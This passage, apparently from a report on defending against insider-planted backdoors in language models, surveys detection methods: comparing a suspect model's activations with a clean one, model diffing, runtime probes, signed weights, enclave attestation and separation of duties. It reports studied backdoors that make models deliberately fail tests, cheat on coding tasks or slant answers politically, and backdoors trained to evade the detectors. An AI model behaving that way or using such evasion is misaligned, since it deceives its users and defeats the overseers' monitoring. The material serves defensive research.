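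Recomputation also fails if the insider altered the trusted copy beforehand. Both copies then contain the same backdoor and produce the same activations, so the comparison shows no difference. To detect this, the operator has to compare the model with a copy the insider never changed.

### Comparing the model with a clean one

Two models trained differently will have different activations even if neither contains a backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) first remove much of this harmless difference. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without learning the backdoor. The researchers then look for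 new prompts on which the two models still disagree.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Across 518 groups of varied prompts, the average disagreement was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. Prompts that were about Harry Potter but didn't contain the trigger scored about 0.0040, or 6 standard deviations above the average, while prompts with the trigger scored 204 above it. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could therefore have found the topic by reading the highest-scoring groups.

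The table gives scores in standard deviations above normal for several suspect models. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Political slant for federal staff | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Hostile reply to a fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Deliberately failing tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
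| Cheating on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship, Qwen 2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

All eight backdoored models in the study scored at least 7.0 on their triggers, but the signal for censorship was much weaker. Some prompts that resembled a trigger also scored high, which helps an auditor narrow the search but would cause false alarms in a runtime monitor. A trigger made of arbitrary characters is harder to find because no ordinary prompt resembles it.

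Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. Without this training, the backdoor responded to every trigger, and the Harry Potter prompts ranked first of the 518 groups. In one evasive version, it responded to 48% of triggers and the group ranked 31st. In the version trained hardest to evade, it responded to 13% and the group ranked 86th. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. That is probably right for this example, but an insider might accept a backdoor that works about half the time, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it. The researchers tested evasion on only one backdoor, and all their suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

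Comparing the weights directly is another option. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare a suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from, a method known as model diffing. They find the main directions in which the two differ and translate each into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Their best method, which compares weights, put a word describing the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. All the tests used a model with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers knew which words to look for.

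They also trained backdoors to evade these methods. One type of evasion hid the backdoor from comparisons of activations and outputs but not from comparisons of weights, and another did the reverse, so no single method withstood both. Using both kinds of comparison would therefore be sensible, although an insider might also combine the evasions. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that backdoors can in principle be undetectable, so no detector of this kind can catch every backdoor.

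Model diffing can also flag harmless training as a backdoor. One check is to train control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. This check showed that two apparent detections reflected only what the model had learned about the prompts. A developer would face the same problem when comparing a new model with an earlier version, because months of legitimate training separate them.

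A clean model can also help build a runtime detector. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier method, *Watch the Weights*, which flags prompts whose activations point strongly along the directions that fine-tuning changed. On some backdoors, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests at a false positive rate below 1%. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found that different backdoors often change the same few sparse-autoencoder features. They report that a classifier trained on one backdoor can detect others it wasn't trained on. If so, a developer could deliberately build a backdoor and use it to train a probe for unknown ones.

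### Signatures, attestation and separation of duties

Each of these comparisons needs a clean copy that the insider hasn't changed. Digital signatures help protect it. The signer first computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has a format that covers a model's weights, configuration, tokeniser and datasets with one signature. An operator could sign a monitor's thresholds and reference data in the same way. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes recording every model signature in a transparency log, so that a rogue insider can't release a model as if the company had signed it. But a valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it, so a model that already had a backdoor when it was signed will still pass the check.

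A signature also can't show what happens after the server loads the file. Hardware attestation covers part of that gap. Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave, designed so that even the machine's administrators can't read or change it. The processor signs a hash of the software running there, so another computer can check that the software is the approved version. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines this with recomputation. The customer reruns parts of the provider's work inside an enclave, uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the records, and checks that the numbers match within a tolerance.

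Running a whole model in an enclave can be slow, so some designs leave most of the work to an ordinary GPU. The enclave then hides test inputs with known answers among the real inputs and stops if a result is wrong. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in this kind of partial protection. Attestation, like a signature, will also confirm a harmful program if someone with enough authority has approved it.

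Operators therefore also need to divide authority between people. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends separating roles and keeping logs that nobody can change, with hashes linking the records so that altering one is detectable. In practice, the person who can replace a model's weights shouldn't also control its monitor, edit the logs or choose which requests to audit. This may still fail if everyone in these roles answers to the same dishonest executive. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, suggests that defenders may need monitoring from an independent source, because safety monitors can be compromised.
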